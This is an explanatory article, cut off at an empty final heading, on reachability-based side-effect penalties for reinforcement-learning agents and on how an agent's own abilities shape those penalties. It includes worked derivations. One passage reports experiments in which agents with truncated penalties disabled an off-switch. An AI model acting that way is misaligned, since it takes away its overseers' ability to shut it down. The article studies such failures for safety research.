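# Reversibility relative to the agent's own abilities in reachability-based side-effect penalties

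## What is a reachability-based side-effect penalty?

A reachability-based side-effect penalty is a term in an artificial agent's reward that subtracts points when the agent makes states of the world harder to reach. AI safety researchers developed such penalties for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from experience which behaviour earns the most reward. The penalty is meant to discourage the agent from disturbing the many things the designer wanted left alone but did not think to list when writing the reward for the task.

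In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrated the problem of side effects with a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer and breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. The designer can subtract points for broken vases, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such harm. Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising "change to the environment" in general, but noted that this is hard to define.

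A side effect is a change to the environment that the agent's task did not require. *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares a robot that breaks a vase while carrying a box with an agent whose task is to make an omelette. Breaking an egg is as irreversible as breaking a vase, but the omelette requires broken eggs, whereas the robot could have walked around the vase. A useful penalty has to stop the robot from breaking the vase and still let the other agent break eggs.

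### The total reward

The literature defines these penalties in terms of a Markov decision process. A state is a full description of the world at one moment, including where the robot stands, where the box is, and whether the vase is whole. An action is something the agent can do in one time step. Most of this work assumes a "no-op", an action that amounts to doing nothing. The transition model gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

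At time $t$ the agent is in state $s_t$, takes action $a_t$ and lands in state $s_{t+1}$. Its total reward for that step is

$$r(s_t,a_t)\;-\;\beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state to which the actual state is compared. The deviation measure $d$ measures the difference between the two states, and the penalty weight $\beta$ sets how much that difference counts against the task reward.

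The trade-off between $r$ and $\beta d$ lets the agent treat the vase and the eggs differently. If the detour round the vase reduces the reward by 2 points, an omelette adds 50, and breaking either object produces the same deviation, then any $\beta$ that puts the penalty $\beta d$ between 2 and 50 will make the robot go round the vase but still let the cook break eggs. A hard rule against irreversible actions would forbid the omelette however large its reward, which is why Krakovna and her co-authors preferred a penalty to a constraint. The right $\beta$ is not obvious in advance. In their experiments, they tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 in each environment and kept the one that worked best.

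*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) showed that most published proposals fit this formula. Apart from the weight, they differ in their baseline state and deviation measure.

### Three baseline states

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. Its weakness is that the world changes even when the agent does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld (a test environment of a few squares) where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a human who will eat it. The agent's goal has nothing to do with the sushi. Yet with the starting state as baseline, two of the three deviation measures they tested led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because eating is irreversible and the agent is penalized for every lost possibility, whoever caused the loss.

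The initial inaction baseline removes this penalty. It is the state that would now hold if the agent had done nothing since the start, and the human eats the sushi in that case too. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed a comparison of this kind in 2017. However, this baseline can lead an agent to undo its own work. If the belt instead carries a vase that is bound to fall off and break, and the agent is rewarded for rescuing it, the agent may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase is broken in the baseline state.

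*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent that. This baseline is the state that would now hold if the agent had replaced only its last action with doing nothing. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent gains nothing by returning it. Krakovna and colleagues adopted this baseline in their 2019 revision. The choice of baseline also affects whether an agent has a reason to repair what it has broken.

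The stepwise version has two problems. First, some actions do their damage later, so a comparison one step ahead can miss most of it. Turner and colleagues therefore had their planning agents simulate several further steps of inaction on both branches before comparing them. Second, doing nothing is sometimes dangerous. When a car is on a winding road, the no-op leads to a crash at nearly every moment. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving the car would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

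### Reachability and unreachability

Reachability measures how well the agent could get from a state $x$ to a state $y$ if it tried. The definition is

$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

$N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. The reachability discount $\gamma_r$ is a factor of at most 1 applied for each step, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance events. The maximum selects the best policy for getting from $x$ to $y$, regardless of which policy the agent is following.

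Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at $y$, since $N$ is then 0, and 0 if the agent can never get there. Between these extremes, the discount $\gamma_r$ determines how much time matters. At $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the value in the 2019 experiments, a state the agent can reach with certainty in ten steps has reachability of about 0.90, and one that takes a hundred steps has about 0.37. At $\gamma_r = 1$, time doesn't matter, and reachability is the highest probability with which any policy ever gets to $y$. In a deterministic environment, that is either 1 or 0. An undiscounted penalty therefore applies only to what the agent can never undo, while a discounted one also applies to what it can undo slowly.

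The idea of keeping an agent able to return to an earlier state is older than the side-effects literature. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) wanted robots to explore without wrecking themselves, and gave the example of a model helicopter that "cannot recover on its own after crashing". They allowed only policies under which the robot, if told to stop exploring, could return to its home state with at least a chosen probability. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) had the agent learn a task policy and a policy for returning to the start together. The return policy's estimate of its own success was used to detect when the task policy was about to enter a state from which the agent could not return.

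Both groups were mainly concerned with learning safely. Carried over to side effects and to any baseline, the same thought gives the unreachability penalty:

$$d_{UR}(s_t;s'_t)=1-R(s_t;s'_t)$$

The agent pays nothing if it can get to the baseline state at once and the full amount, 1, if it never can.

### Relative reachability

Once the baseline state is out of reach, the unreachability penalty is at its maximum, so an agent receives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna (2018) called this a "what the hell effect" in *AI Safety*, and relative reachability replaced unreachability to remove it.

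The new measure looks at every state and not only at the baseline. For each state $s$ in the set of all states $S$, it takes the amount by which $s$ is less reachable from where the agent is than from the baseline state, and it averages these losses:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\bigl(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\bigr)$$

(The 2018 version added the losses up without dividing by the number of states, and used the word "coverage" for reachability.)

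Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases that the agent can break but not repair. The four possible states are both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. The agent can reach all four from the state with both whole. After it breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach the state with both whole or the state with only the second broken, so the undiscounted penalty is 2/4, or 1/2. With discounting, the penalty is slightly less, $(1+\gamma_r)/4$, because the state with only the second broken was already one step away from the state with both whole. Breaking the second vase as well makes a third state unreachable and raises the undiscounted penalty to 3/4. The unreachability penalty would be 1 after the first break and still 1 after the second.

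The penalty grows with the damage, but each additional broken vase adds less to it. The following extension of the example to $n$ vases is a derivation, not a published result. There are $2^n$ states, and an agent that has broken $k$ vases can still reach $2^{n-k}$ of them, so the undiscounted penalty is $1-2^{-k}$. The first broken vase adds 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and the eleventh about 0.0005. An agent that has broken ten vases therefore has very little incentive to avoid breaking another. Relative reachability weakens the "what the hell effect" considerably for the first few objects and hardly at all after that, at least when every combination of whole and broken objects counts as an equally important state. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, though their reason is that people value some states far more than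 others.

The experiments showed a clear difference between the unreachability and relative reachability penalties. In one gridworld, a box stands between the agent and its goal, and the agent can push the box but not pull it. The shortest route jams the box in a corner permanently, while a slightly longer one leaves it movable. On either route the agent ends up on the far side of the box and cannot restore the starting arrangement, so the unreachability penalty is at its maximum both ways. Agents with that penalty took the short route under all three baselines, while agents with the relative reachability penalty took the longer one. These worlds were tiny, and according to the paper, the exact relative reachability measure is intractable in anything much larger because it requires the reachability of every state from every other.

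### Attainable utility, and whether gains count

Turner and colleagues approached the matter from a different side. They assumed that the designer's reward was probably wrong and would need correcting later, and asked how an agent could avoid ruining its chances under the corrected version. Their answer was to have it preserve its ability to pursue a range of other goals. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be a set of auxiliary reward functions, and let $V_r(s)$ be the most reward of kind $r$ that the agent could collect from state $s$ onwards if it set out to do so. In the notation used so far, the attainable utility penalty is

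$$d_{AU}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\bigl|V_r(s'_t)-V_r(s_t)\bigr|$$

Their own version compares the agent's action directly with the no-op. It divides the total change by the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, so the units of reward do not matter. They drew these goals at random and found that as few as five were enough to make the agent behave cautiously.

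The two measures are closely related. If each auxiliary goal is "be in state $s$", with one goal per state, then the value of a goal is the reachability of its state. The choice of goals affects the penalty, however, as another derivation shows. With one goal per vase, each worth 1 while that vase can still be kept whole and 0 afterwards, every broken vase adds the same penalty, $1/n$, instead of the shrinking penalty in the previous example.

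The vertical bars in the formula mark a separate design choice, the use of an absolute difference, which counts both losses and gains. The relative reachability formula above uses a truncated difference, which counts only losses. Turner and colleagues defend penalizing gains in ability with the example of an off-switch. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being shut down and unable to pursue any goal, then disabling the switch leaves it better able to pursue every goal than the baseline does. A truncated difference does not penalize this gain, but an absolute difference penalizes it heavily. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with the initial inaction baseline. Agents with truncated versions of relative reachability and attainable utility disabled the switch, while those with absolute versions left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues also warn that the absolute form can hold an agent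 back from making desirable changes.

Recent papers still use these constructions. *Learning to Undo* (2025) subtracts from the reward a weight times one minus the estimated reversibility of each action, which is the same form as the unreachability penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) starts from attainable utility but argues that the original method gives no principled way to choose the penalty weight and no guarantee on how often the agent will do harm. Researchers also still study learned returns to the start. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) used eight simulated manipulation tasks to test agents that train without human resets, and reports that their performance collapsed as the tasks became less recoverable.

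### Whose policies?

Reachability is defined using a maximum over the agent's own policies, so it depends on what that agent can do. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, objected that people can fix vases, so a state with an intact vase might still be reachable after the vase breaks. Krakovna replied that discounting accounts for this: if mending takes time, states with an intact vase are less reachable than they would have been if the agent had gone around it. This is right for an agent that can mend vases, but if the agent can't, those states have reachability 0 at any discount, and the penalty for breaking the vase is larger.

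Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call relative reachability and attainable utility "indexical" because both measure impact by what the agent itself can attain. By contrast, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) counts a side effect as reversible if either the agent or some outside intervention can undo it. If a robot breaks a vase that the vase's owner could glue together, but the robot can neither mend it nor get anyone to mend it, the damage is reversible under that definition but permanent under the reachability formula.

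## Where do the agent's own abilities enter the calculation?

The maximum over policies is the most visible place where an agent's abilities affect reachability, but there are others. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the revised version of the relative reachability paper, also wrote the definition in a recursive form that lays them all out. For two different states $x$ and $y$,

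$$R(x;y)=\gamma_r\,\max_{a\in A}\;\sum_{z\in S}p(z\mid x,a)\,R(z;y)$$

and $R(y;y)=1$. Here $A$ is the set of actions the agent has, and $p(z\mid x,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ takes it from $x$ to $z$. The agent picks the action after which $y$ is, on average, most reachable, and the factor $\gamma_r$ accounts for the step this took.

### Actions, model, planning and speed

The action set $A$ limits what the agent can do in one step. A robot that cannot apply glue has no path from "vase broken" to "vase whole", so the reachability of the whole vase is 0. If a designer adds an action and changes nothing else, no reachability can fall, because the agent can always ignore the new action. The penalty may still rise or fall, because it is a difference between two reachabilities.

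The transition model $p$ describes the world, but it also contains the agent's skill. The chance that "apply glue" leads to a whole vase depends on how steady the robot's gripper is. A short derivation shows how much this matters. Suppose each attempt at mending takes one step and succeeds with probability $q$, and a failed attempt leaves the pieces as they were. The reachability of the whole vase is then

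$$\frac{q\,\gamma_r}{1-\gamma_r(1-q)}$$

At $\gamma_r=0.99$, reachability is 0.99 for a robot that always succeeds, 0.91 for one that succeeds one time in ten, and 0.50 for one that succeeds one time in a hundred. Without discounting, it is 1 for all three, because even a clumsy robot can keep trying until it succeeds. If a failed attempt ruins the pieces, however, reachability is only $q\gamma_r$, which is about 0.10 instead of 0.91 for the robot that succeeds one time in ten.

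In practice, an agent has to rely on its own model, which may be wrong. The agents in these experiments treated any two states as unconnected until they had seen a route between them, so an agent that had never tried glue would treat a break as irreversible, just as an agent that couldn't use glue would.

The maximum assumes perfect planning, so an agent that can plan only five steps ahead still gets credit for a repair that takes twenty. Krakovna and her co-authors also point out that discounted reachability accounts for time but not reward, so a state one step away counts as almost fully reachable even if that step brings a large negative reward. They suggest adding a term for such negative rewards. Without that term, a robot counts as able to replace a vase even if doing so would take all its owner's money.

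Because reachability is discounted, it depends on how quickly the agent can undo a change as well as whether it can. At $\gamma_r=0.99$, cutting a repair from 100 steps to 50 raises reachability from 0.37 to 0.61. Speed is measured in the agent's steps rather than in seconds, so two robots that each need 100 actions get the same reachability even if one acts ten times as fast, unless the designer ties the length of a step to real time.

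The calculation so far assumes that the agent either reaches the target state or doesn't. But a glued vase has seams, so it isn't exactly in its original state. For large environments, Krakovna and colleagues propose a variant that gives partial credit for getting close, so the quality of the agent's repair also counts. It replaces the all-or-nothing test with $e^{-\delta}$, where $\delta$ measures the distance between the state the agent reaches and the target state. If time doesn't matter, the original state has reachability 0.90 for a robot whose best repair leaves the vase at distance 0.1 from it, and 0.37 for a robot whose best repair leaves the vase at distance 1.

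### What "indexical" means

Naiff and Goel call these penalties "indexical", which is Stuart Armstrong's term. Linguists use the word for expressions such as "I" and "here", which refer to different things depending on who is speaking. Similarly, the meaning of "what I could undo" depends on which agent the penalty applies to.

Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) illustrates this with a gridworld that has a red button. The penalty uses a single auxiliary goal, which gives a reward the first time any robot steps on the button, but the penalty depends on how quickly the agent itself could trigger that reward. If a second robot that the agent doesn't control is standing beside the button while the agent is far away, the value of the goal still reflects the agent's own distance. Armstrong describes the penalty as "defined in terms of the agent's future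 potential actions".

By contrast, Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020) uses a proposal called "twenty billion questions", which compares the expected values of a very large number of variables in the actual state and the baseline state. If one of the variables is the number of whole vases in the room, breaking the only vase changes that variable from 1 to 0, whether or not the agent could mend the vase. The comparison doesn't depend on anyone's abilities, but it doesn't account for reversibility either. A vase that the agent has moved to another shelf counts as changed until somebody moves it back, however easy that would be.

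### Tools in the world and skills in the agent

An ability can affect the relative reachability penalty in two different ways. Let $\theta$ stand for everything about the agent that goes into the reachability function: its actions, its model of their effects, its planning and its discount. For every state $s$, the penalty compares $R_\theta(s'_t;s)$ with $R_\theta(s_t;s)$.

A tube of glue in the cupboard is part of the state, so it can be present in the baseline state $s'_t$ and missing from the actual state $s_t$, or the other way round. The agent's knowledge of how to use the glue is part of $\theta$, which is the same in both terms.

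The following derivation shows the difference. A room contains one vase and a tube of glue that never runs out. The agent can break the vase and can throw the glue away, but it can't get more glue. There are four states, since the vase is whole or broken and the glue is there or gone. In the baseline state, the vase is whole and the glue is there. There is no discounting.

| What the agent has done | Penalty if it can use glue | Penalty if it cannot |
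|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Broken the vase | 0 | 1/2 |
| Thrown away the glue | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Throwing away the glue adds 1/2 to every agent's penalty, because neither state with glue in it can be reached again. For an agent that knows how to mend, it also raises the added penalty for breaking the vase from 0 to 1/4.

A change in skill, by contrast, moves the agent from one column of the table to the other without changing the room. If an agent forgets how to mend before it has touched anything, its penalty stays at 0, because the loss lowers reachability equally from the actual state and the baseline state. After that, breaking the vase would incur a penalty of 1/2. If an agent instead breaks the vase and then learns to mend, its penalty drops from 1/2 to 0 even though the vase is still broken.

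Whoever writes the model decides where to draw the line between state and function. In one version of Armstrong's gridworld, the agent's legs are objects that it can give to a robot it has built. It can then no longer reach the red button, so a penalty on lost ability applies. A designer could similarly include the agent's memory in the state, and then forgetting how to mend would also count as a loss. In the gridworld experiments, the state consists of objects on a grid and does not include what the agent has learned.

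### The Box gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test environments for safety problems. One of them is the clearest published example of irreversibility that depends on the limits of the agent's actions. In it, a box is in the agent's way, and the agent can move left, right, up and down. If the agent walks into the box, the box moves one tile in the same direction, provided that tile is empty; otherwise the move fails. The agent can't pull or lift the box, so it can't get it out of a corner, though a person could pick it up.

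The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. Leike and colleagues also keep a score that the agent never observes, which represents what the designers really want. This score equals the reward, minus 5 if the box ends up against a continuous wall or minus 10 if it ends up in a corner. They chose these positions because they are irreversible, but an agent that could pull the box could reverse them, so the designers' standard of harm depends on what the agent can do.

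Krakovna and colleagues trained their agents in this world with tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward for each action in each state. The proportion of random, exploratory actions fell steadily from 1 to 0 over 9,000 episodes and stayed at 0 for another 1,000. From the eight values of $\beta$, which ranged from 0.1 to 300, they chose the one with the best hidden score over the last 100 episodes. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds and rescaled them so that 1 means the agent took the longer, safe path and 0 means it took the short one and left the box in the corner.

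On this scale the unreachability penalty scored 0, no better than having no penalty, while relative reachability and attainable utility both scored close to 1. The researchers chose $\beta$ by the hidden score, so every penalty was tuned with some knowledge of what the designers wanted. Even with this advantage, none of the eight weights would have raised the unreachability penalty's score above 0.

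We can derive what would happen if the agent could also pull the box by using a smaller world, a corridor of four cells with the agent in the first and the box in the second. The agent can't get past the box, so there are six possible states, one for each pair of cells with the agent on the left. The baseline is the starting arrangement, and there is no discounting.

| Agent's actions | Penalty | After one push | After two pushes (box against the end wall) |
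|---|---|---|---|
| Push only | Unreachability | 1 | 1 |
| Push only | Relative reachability | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Push and pull | Either | 0 | 0 |

An agent that can only push loses access to one state with the first push and two more with the second. If it can also pull the box by stepping backwards, it can exactly reverse every push, so all six states are always reachable.

The same argument applies to the Box gridworld if we ignore the goal tile, which ends the episode on both routes. An agent that can pull incurs no undiscounted penalty on either route, at any $\beta$. It loses a point for each extra step, so it takes the short route and leaves the box in the corner. It would get 0 under the original scoring, the same as an agent with no side-effect penalty. Discounting would bring back a small penalty for the steps needed to pull the box out again.

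Whether that is a failure depends on what the designers' 10 points were meant to penalize. If it was the permanent loss of the box's old position, the deduction is no longer justified, because the loss is no longer permanent. If it was the nuisance to people who will find a box wedged in a corner, the deduction is still just as justified, because the agent's ability to pull helps those people only if the agent uses it.

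These figures for a pulling agent are predictions from the definition, not measurements. Krakovna and colleagues varied the baseline, the deviation measure, the discount, and whether gains count as well as losses, but they kept the agent's moves the same. A direct test would hold the world and the penalty fixed and give different agents different moves. This would take little work because the open-source package *gym sokoban* already includes a version of Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle that inspired the Box gridworld, in which the player can also pull. According to its documentation, that version has no irreversible moves.

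### Attainable utility and the reference agent

Switching from reachability to attainable utility doesn't remove the dependence. Krakovna and colleagues show that both measures are instances of one general form,

$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\sum_{x}w_x\,f\bigl(V_x(s'_t)-V_x(s_t)\bigr)$$

where $x$ ranges over whatever the designer wants to keep available, $w_x$ is a weight, and $f$ determines whether gains count. $V_x$ is the reachability of a state in relative reachability and the value of an auxiliary goal in attainable utility. A designer can change the weights, the list of goals and the treatment of gains without affecting the agent's role in the calculation, because that role lies in $V_x$, and in both cases $V_x$ is a maximum over what the agent itself could do. An auxiliary goal of "keep the vase whole" may sound like a fact about the vase. What enters the penalty is how well this agent could bring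 it about.

A later method looks at first as if it might supply an outside standard. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, started from the thought that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. An agent that has broken the vase can't later put flowers in it. Instead of a penalty, the agent receives an extra reward for still being able to carry out a future task. Written in terms of reachability, the extra reward in state $s$ is

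$$\frac{\beta\,D}{|S|}\sum_{g\in S}R(s;g)$$

Each future task is to reach one goal state $g$, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. The factor $D$ is 1 once the current task is over and $1-\gamma$ before that, where $\gamma$ is the ordinary discount on reward. The method also uses $\gamma$ in place of $\gamma_r$ to calculate reachability.

On its own, this reward made agents take the sushi off the conveyor belt, since a future task might involve the sushi. The researchers therefore added a "reference agent". While the real agent starts from the actual state, the reference agent starts from the state that would now hold had the agent followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. Both then set out, hypothetically, for the same goal state. Whichever arrives first waits for the other, and the real agent earns the reward only when both are there. If the real agent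 needs $n$ steps and the reference agent $n'$, the task is worth

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')}\right]$$

An agent now gains no reward by saving the sushi, because the reference agent can't reach a state where the sushi is still there.

The reference agent is a copy of the real agent that starts from a different state. It has the same actions and transition model and follows the same optimal policies, so if the designer gives the agent a pull action, the reference agent gets one too. Krakovna and colleagues show that, in deterministic environments, the method produces the same incentives as relative reachability. The agent receives the smaller of $\gamma^{n}$ and $\gamma^{n'}$, which falls short of $\gamma^{n'}$ by $\max(0,\gamma^{n'}-\gamma^{n})$. With $\gamma=0.99$, $n=100$ and $n'=10$, the agent gets 0.37 instead of 0.90, and relative reachability would count the same loss of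 0.54 for that state.

In the Box gridworld, future-task agents that used exact calculation averaged no side effects per episode, compared with one both for agents with no extra reward and for agents that earned it only for being able to return to the start. When a neural network estimated the values, the average was 0.22. In a larger puzzle with three boxes and three coins, the exact method ran out of memory, and the approximate one averaged 1.04 side effects, compared with 3 for agents with no extra reward. The tuning was also stricter than in the earlier experiments. For the exact agents, the researchers chose the largest $\beta$ that still let the agent earn full reward on its current task, without consulting a hidden score. But these agents, too, all had the same moves, and could push boxes but not pull them.

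Because the reference agent shares the agent's abilities, the formula also gives the agent no reward for preserving options that only others could use. Suppose a potter could turn a lump of clay in the room into a bowl, but the agent could not. Neither the agent nor the reference agent can reach a state with a finished bowl, so the task of reaching one is worth 0 whatever happens to the clay. If the agent destroys the clay, it loses the reward for states that contain a lump of clay, but nothing for the bowls the potter can no longer make. Relative reachability has the same gap, since a state that is unreachable from both the baseline state and the current state contributes $\max(0-0,\,0)=0$.

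## Does a more capable agent always receive a smaller penalty?

A more capable agent does not always receive a smaller penalty. Learning to repair things usually reduces an agent's penalty for breaking them, but learning to use things in more ways can increase it. An example with one vase and four robots shows both effects. The figures in the example and the three general results that follow are derived from the published definitions and are not themselves published findings.

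### Four robots and a vase

A vase can stand intact on a table, a shelf, a windowsill or the floor, or it can be broken. That makes five states, if we ignore where the robot is. All four robots can break the vase in one step, and they differ in what else they can do with it:

- The bumper can do nothing else.
- The carrier can also move an intact vase from any of the four places to any other in one step.
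- The slow mender can carry the vase and can also mend it, which takes ten steps.
- The fast mender can carry the vase and mend it in two steps.

In the baseline state a vase is intact on the table, and in the actual state it is broken. A mended vase ends up on the table and counts as intact. The reachability discount is 0.99.

To calculate the penalties, we need each state's reachability from the baseline state and from the actual state. A mender has to mend the vase before carrying it to the shelf, so the shelf is one step further away than the table.

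| Robot | Baseline to table | Baseline to each other place | Broken to table | Broken to each other place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carrier | 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow mender | 1 | 0.99 | $0.99^{10}\approx 0.904$ | $0.99^{11}\approx 0.895$ |
| Fast mender | 1 | 0.99 | $0.99^{2}\approx 0.980$ | $0.99^{3}\approx 0.970$ |

The table leaves out the fifth state, "broken". Its reachability is 0.99 from the baseline state and 1 from the actual state, where the vase is broken. The truncated difference counts only decreases in reachability, so this state adds nothing to any robot's penalty.

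The relative reachability penalty adds up the losses for the table and the three other places, then divides by five:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Bumper:}\quad & \tfrac15\,[(1-0)+3(0-0)] = 0.2\\
\text{Carrier:}\quad & \tfrac15\,[(1-0)+3(0.99-0)] = 0.794\\
\text{Slow mender:}\quad & \tfrac15\,[(1-0.99^{10})+3(0.99-0.99^{11})] \approx 0.076\\
\text{Fast mender:}\quad & \tfrac15\,[(1-0.99^{2})+3(0.99-0.99^{3})] \approx 0.016
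\end{aligned}$$

The unreachability penalty depends only on the "broken to table" column. It is 1 for both the bumper and the carrier, $1-0.99^{10}\approx 0.096$ for the slow mender and $1-0.99^{2}\approx 0.020$ for the fast mender.

The carrier's penalty for the broken vase is about four times the bumper's and fifty times the fast mender's, even though the owner's loss is the same in each case.

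### More actions can only lower the unreachability penalty

Extra actions can't lower any reachability, as long as they leave the effects of the agent's old actions unchanged, because the agent can always ignore them. So for any two states $x$ and $y$,

$$R_{\text{new}}(x;y)\;\ge\;R_{\text{old}}(x;y)$$

The unreachability penalty falls as the baseline state becomes more reachable. For a fixed pair of states, extra actions can therefore lower the penalty but never raise it. In the example, the penalty stays at 1 when the bumper learns to carry, because carrying doesn't repair a broken vase, and drops to 0.096 when the carrier learns to mend.

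Both conditions matter. A new ability can get in the way of an old one. For example, a heavy gluing arm could stop a robot from climbing the stairs to fetch the glue. A more capable agent may also end up in a different state from a weaker one. A robot strong enough to knock down a wall could incur a penalty that the bumper never would, because the bumper can't damage the wall.

### Relative reachability can rise or fall

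Each loss in relative reachability is the reachability of a state from the baseline state minus its reachability from the actual state. If an extra action raises the first term by more than the second, the loss grows. When the bumper learns to carry, the reachability of the shelf, the windowsill and the floor rises from 0 to 0.99 in the baseline state but stays at 0 once the vase is broken. Breaking the vase now makes three more states unreachable, so the robot's penalty rises from 0.2 to 0.794. Mending lowers the loss because it raises the second term and leaves the first unchanged, so the slow mender's penalty is only 0.076.

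For a robot that can carry the vase and mend it in $m$ steps, the whole calculation reduces to

$$\frac{1+3\gamma_r}{5}\,\bigl(1-\gamma_r^{\,m}\bigr)$$

The fraction reflects how widely the robot can use an intact vase, and the bracket reflects how much of that use it loses while the vase is broken. For a robot that can mend but can't carry, the fraction is 1/5, and a ten-step repair gives a penalty of 0.019. If that robot learned to carry, its penalty would rise to 0.076. Learning to carry therefore raises the penalty whether or not the robot can already mend, but by 0.057 if it can, compared with 0.594 if it can't.

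In the long run, faster repair affects the penalty more than wider use does. With $n$ places for the vase instead of four, the fraction becomes $(1+(n-1)\gamma_r)/(n+1)$, which is always below 1, so wider use can raise the penalty only by a limited amount. Faster repair can bring the penalty as close to zero as the length of a time step allows. A robot that keeps improving at both will therefore eventually receive a small penalty.

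The bumper receives a low penalty because all it can do with an intact vase is leave it where it stands. Repair plays no part, since the bumper can't mend the vase any more than the carrier can. Relative reachability assigns only a small penalty to most damage done by a robot that can do very little with the things around it.

### The ceiling for an agent that can always get back

Suppose the world is deterministic and the agent can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps. Then every reachability is at least $\gamma_r^{D}$, and none is more than 1. The loss for each state is therefore at most $1-\gamma_r^{D}$, and since the relative reachability penalty is an average of these losses,

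$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)\;\le\;1-\gamma_r^{\,D}$$

The same ceiling applies to the unreachability penalty. It also applies if gains count as well as losses, because two numbers between $\gamma_r^{D}$ and 1 can't differ by more than $1-\gamma_r^{D}$. Without discounting, the ceiling is zero, so the agent receives no penalty whatever it does.

For the fast mender, $D$ is 3, the number of steps from a broken vase to an intact one on the shelf. The ceiling on the fast mender's penalty is about 0.030, and the actual penalty is 0.016.

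No real agent can reach every state from every other state. For example, it can't restore a burnt letter if nobody remembers what the letter said. But a similar ceiling holds if the agent can get from the actual state back to the baseline state in $d$ steps. It can then reach everything it could have reached from the baseline state, at most $d$ steps later, so each loss is at most $1-\gamma_r^{d}$, even if many other states are unreachable. The ceiling also holds in a stochastic world. If the return takes a random number of steps $N$ with average $d$, the reachability of the baseline state is still at least $\gamma_r^{d}$, because the average of $\gamma_r^{N}$ is never less than $\gamma_r$ raised to the average of $N$.

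Naiff and Goel come closest to this conclusion in published work. They argue that gaining power "breaks reachability constraints" because a powerful enough agent has so many actions available that it can change the world drastically and still be able to reach its goals. They don't derive a formula, but the ceiling above shows how quickly the constraint weakens as the way back gets shorter.

Attainable utility has the same weakness, at least if the auxiliary goals never give negative rewards. An agent that can return to the baseline state in $d$ steps can pursue any goal from there as well as before, only $d$ steps late. It keeps at least a fraction $\gamma_r^{d}$ of the value it could have obtained, so it loses at most a fraction $1-\gamma_r^{d}$.

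In one of the gridworld experiments, Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for rescuing a vase from the conveyor belt. The undiscounted, truncated penalties for the rescue were zero because the agent could put the vase back. This was an advantage there, since the agent then had no reason to put it back. Undiscounted relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline was one of the combinations that did best across all the environments. It would also never penalize an agent that could undo everything.

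### Better prediction can raise the penalty

So far "more capable" has meant able to do more, but an agent can also become better at predicting, and this may increase its penalty. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic environment almost any action changes something, such as the weather some weeks later. An agent with a powerful physics engine can foresee those changes and is penalized for them. It may do nothing unless the penalty weight is very small, and with a very small weight it may cause real damage. Lindner and colleagues don't recommend making agents worse at prediction, since an agent has to foresee its side effects to avoid them.

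The more finely an agent describes the world, the fewer states it can return to. On AXRP, Daniel Filan gave the extreme case of an agent that would have to return every air molecule to its old position. Krakovna answered that the state description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing the differences people care about.

We can see the effect on the menders by supposing that the robots learn to tell a glued vase from one that was never broken. There are now nine states: never broken in four places, glued in four places, and broken. After a break, none of the robots can get back to the four states in which the vase was never broken. A mender can reach the glued states, but breaking the vase brought those closer, so they add no loss. The menders' penalty is now

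$$\frac{1+3(0.99)}{9}\approx 0.441$$

and the carrier's is exactly the same. The ability to mend no longer reduces the penalty at all, because what it produces no longer counts as the old vase.

So whether an agent that can repair damage gets a smaller penalty depends on whether its repair is good enough under the description of the world being used. A designer can try to choose that description, but Lindner and colleagues warn that an advanced system may benefit from changing its own features as it learns to predict better, and the designer would then lose control over how fine-grained those features are.

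### What happens to a fixed penalty weight

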